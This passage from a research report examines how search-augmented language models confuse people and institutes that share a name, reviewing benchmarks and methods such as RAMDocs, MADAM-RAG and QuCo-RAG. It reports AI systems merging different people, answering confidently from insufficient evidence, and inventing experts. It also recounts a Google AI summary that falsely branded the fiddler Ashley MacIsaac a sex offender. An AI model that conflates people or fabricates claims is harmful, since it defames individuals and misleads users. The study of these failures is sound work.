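All five models treated different entities with the same name as one in about a fifth of their answers. GPT-4 gave complete answers most often but merged entities as often as Llama 2 7B. Adding two worked examples of complete answers to the prompt raised GPT-4's share of complete answers to 58.6 per cent and lowered its share of merged answers to 12.8 per cent. The examples did not change how often Mistral merged entities.

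The figures for merged answers are probably somewhat too high, because the sorting software put any answer that fitted no other type into this group. For example, an answer that gave Felix Grundy's name and dates, then added that "another senator of that name" served from 1929 to 1930, would count as merged although it would mislead no reader.

The models handled individual passages well enough. When they received a passage about one bearer of a name, their answers contained 77 to 86 per cent of the words in the expected answer. When they received passages about several bearers, their answers contained 39 to 63 per cent. Part of that drop occurred because the task required every valid answer, and GPT-3.5 often stopped after one.

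Checking an answer against its sources may not reveal that it has merged entities with the same name. In every test, at least 84 per cent of the words in the models' answers came from the passages. In the Grundy example, both sets of dates are accurate, and the answer is wrong only in implying that they belong to one man.

The five models date from 2023, so current models may merge less often. The questions also didn't indicate which bearer of the name the person meant, so they test whether a model reports an ambiguity, but not whether it can find the right founder when a question mentions Harrowmere.

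### When documents disagree

Web pages can give conflicting information about a name because they describe different people or because one of them is wrong. Suppose two pages give different birth years for Michael Jordan. If one is about the basketball player and the other is about the computer scientist, a good answer includes both years. If both are about the player, at least one year is wrong, and the answer should leave it out.

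Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, combined these problems in RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigDocs, kept one to three valid answers for each, and found one to three web passages to support each answer. They then added up to two passages in which they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages. On average, each question had 5.5 passages, 3.8 of which supported a valid answer.

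The best existing method, using Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 32.6 per cent for exact matches. All the existing methods did worse as the number of passages supporting each answer became more uneven.

That is a problem for the Harrowmere institute, which will nearly always have fewer pages in the search results than the laboratory. If nine pages give an opening date of 1962 and one gives 2011, a system designed to filter out misinformation might discard the 2011 page. This is sensible if all ten pages are about the laboratory, but if the 2011 page is about Harrowmere, it is the only one that answers the question.

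Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method called MADAM-RAG. It works in three steps:

1. A separate copy of the model reads each passage and answers from that passage alone.
2. An aggregator, which is another use of the model, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons.
3. Each copy sees the summary and can revise its answer, and the process repeats for a limited number of rounds.

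A single passage about Harrowmere therefore produces its own answer, even if many more passages are about the laboratory. On AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG with Llama 3.3 70B was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than Astute RAG, an earlier method that groups passages and filters out misinformation. Wang and colleagues report that much room for improvement remains on RAMDocs, especially when some answers have more support than others.

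The aggregator still needs evidence that two passages concern different entities. If the Harrowmere page gives the institute's location and staff size, the difference is clear. But a page that contains only "the Institute for Soil and Water Research opened in 2011" looks just like a mistake about the laboratory.

### Empty searches and near matches

Before replying, a system might check whether its documents contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. Checking this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it for new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of sufficiency matched human labels for 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

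The researchers then compared how models answered when given sufficient and insufficient documents. Large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well with sufficient documents, but with insufficient ones they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often made errors or declined even with sufficient documents.

Models that declined to answer whenever the documents lacked enough information would lose many right answers, because the strongest models were correct 35 to 62 per cent of the time in those cases. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the label for whether the documents were sufficient and the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of the model's given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent.

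The definition works well for some ambiguous names. A document that says only that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

But a sufficiency check can approve an answer about the wrong entity. Suppose someone asks who founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research, and the search returns only pages about the laboratory. Those pages name a founder and contain no sign that another institute exists, so they count as sufficient. The model would probably also assign high confidence to the answer "Okerlund", so adding its confidence to the check wouldn't help. If the question mentioned Harrowmere, the same pages would be insufficient, and the system would have a reason to decline or search again.

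A search that finds nothing is less risky. Jung and Gonen, who created PhantomBench, informally observed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline questions about invented items, probably because no pages match. They give no figures. They also warn that a chatbot may still fabricate an answer when a search for a rare term returns a few matches.

Failing to find the right page could therefore have different results for the two institutes. A failed search for Tavrinmoor would return nothing, or pages about institutes with visibly different names, which should make the model more likely to decline. For the Harrowmere institute, the search would return pages about other institutes with exactly the same name, and the model could easily answer from them.

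### A false summary about a musician

In December 2025, Canadian news outlets reported that a First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI summary that falsely described him as a sex offender. The summary had apparently combined his biography with information about another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised to MacIsaac.

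This answer merged two men. Plenty had been written about the career of MacIsaac, the victim, so a shortage of text can't explain the error. The men didn't need to share a full name to be confused. An outside observer can't tell whether the search missed the pages that would have distinguished them or the model combined pages about both.

The case doesn't show how common such errors are. No published test from 2026 appears to measure how often search agents, which run several searches and read the results, confuse people who share a name. Wang and Song ran a fairly similar test, using short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names. Two of the three models they tested never confused the person with the celebrity, but each text was about only one person, and the models didn't have to search.

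*mimeo*, which describes a tool that collects a person's published work, shows how much documents can help with obscure facts about people. An agent with the tool's notes correctly answered all 20 questions, each based on a single source. Without sources, it never got more than 10 right. The comparison favours the tool because the questions came from the pages behind its notes. The comparison also doesn't test people who share a name.

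The tool also checks quotations against the saved pages. In eight test runs, it removed 41 of 311 quotations because the words didn't match. According to the paper, though, a match doesn't prove who said the words or that the page is about the right person. The same is true of the links that search assistants add to their answers. For example, a link to the laboratory's website would fully support the claim that Okerlund founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research.

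### Invented experts in search results

A search that returns nothing can warn that a person was invented, but only as long as invented people have no web pages. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that language models reuse certain names when asked to make up an expert, and that these names now appear on websites and in academic repositories.

Nine Claude models each received 30 requests for a fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. When asked for two people, it paired her with Marcus Chen in 23 per cent of responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash called its expert Aris Thorne 93 per cent of the time. This repetition was much less common in some later models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Elena Vasquez less than 10 per cent of the time.

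The researchers then searched the web for these names. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes listed Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as members of its expert team. Another site listed Elena Vasquez among its clinical staff, with a portrait that the researchers traced to a stock photo library. They also found 436 publication records on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, under the names the models used most often.

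The largest group was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records there attributed to two journals that don't exist. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99 per cent were registered in March or April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers had searched by journal, not by name.

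The false journals and dates are strong evidence that the records are fraudulent. The evidence that a model chose the authors' names is weaker, because among the most frequent authors, only Vasquez had a name that also stood out in the tests of models. There are also real people named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that some of the people they classed as invented might be real.

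These records could mislead a search assistant in two ways. It might repeat an invented expert's biography, with a link, when an empty search would have led it to decline to answer. It might also confuse an invented expert with a real person of the same name. Suppose a real hydrologist called Elena Vasquez has 12 web pages about her work. If each of the 77 Zenodo papers counts as one more page, only 12 of the 89 pages under that name, or about 13 per cent, are about her.

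Brzozowski and Chung didn't test whether search assistants make these mistakes. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records by May 2026. But they all have genuine DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers, so other databases can collect them automatically.

### Deciding when to search

The PopQA researchers used page views to decide when a model should search. A newer method uses the training text itself. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, describe a system that counts names in the 4 trillion tokens behind the open OLMo-2 models. It makes two checks:

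- Before the model answers, the system counts how often each entity in the question appears in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia.
- After each sentence, the system extracts the pairs of entities that the sentence connects. If a pair never appears within the same 1,000 tokens of training text, it searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

For example, the researchers asked who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* is. The title is rare, so the system searched and found the director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then said his mother was Anna Żuławski. Those two names never appear together in the training text, so the system searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

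On a set of questions that combine several facts, OLMo-2 7B answered 20.1 per cent correctly without searching, 25.3 per cent with the best earlier method and 32.7 per cent with QuCo-RAG. The same counts also helped models whose training data is secret, probably because large collections of web text overlap. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 50.1 to 59.7 per cent with QuCo-RAG, but was 48.3 per cent with OpenAI's own web search. The comparison with web search favours QuCo-RAG because it searched only Wikipedia, where the questions came from.

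Min and colleagues didn't test shared names, but these could cause problems. In the running example, the system would search for "Tavrinmoor Institute", which has 12 matches in the training text, but not for "Institute for Soil and Water Research", which has 4,000.

Adding the town to the question might not be enough. If "Harrowmere" appears 40 times, the average count is (4,000 + 40) ÷ 2, or 2,020, which is still above the threshold. Using the lowest count instead of the average would trigger a search, and so would raising the threshold to 10,000. Neither change had much effect on accuracy in the researchers' tests, so a developer could probably make the system safer for generic names with little downside.

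The check on each sentence has a more serious weakness. The table shows how it would treat four possible answers about the Harrowmere institute, assuming each founder's name appears near the institute's name wherever a page discusses that founder.

| Answer | Do the names and dates appear near the institute's name? | Does the system search? |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Brandvold founded it in 2011. | Yes | No |
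| Henrik Aldous founded it in 1987. | Aldous never does | Yes |
| Paul Okerlund founded it in 1962. | Yes, on pages about the laboratory | No |
| Ilse Brandvold founded it in 1962. | Yes, but on pages about different institutes | No |

The check catches the fabrication but misses both errors that come from the shared name. It has a similar problem with ordinary names. On questions that the system answered wrongly, the check flagged only about half of the false sentences. In 59 to 68 per cent of those it missed, the two entities appeared together in the training text, but the model stated the wrong relationship between them.

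The researchers also searched the training text for the whole claim, including the relationship. This raised the share of false sentences the system caught to between 77 and 81 per cent, but required 39 to 51 per cent more searches. The system still wouldn't catch the Okerlund answer if a page about the laboratory contained the same words.

Even when the check triggers a search, the search may find the wrong institute. The system builds its query from only an entity's name and the relationship. After the fabricated answer about Henrik Aldous, it would search for something like "Institute for Soil and Water Research founded by", leaving out Harrowmere even if the person had mentioned it.
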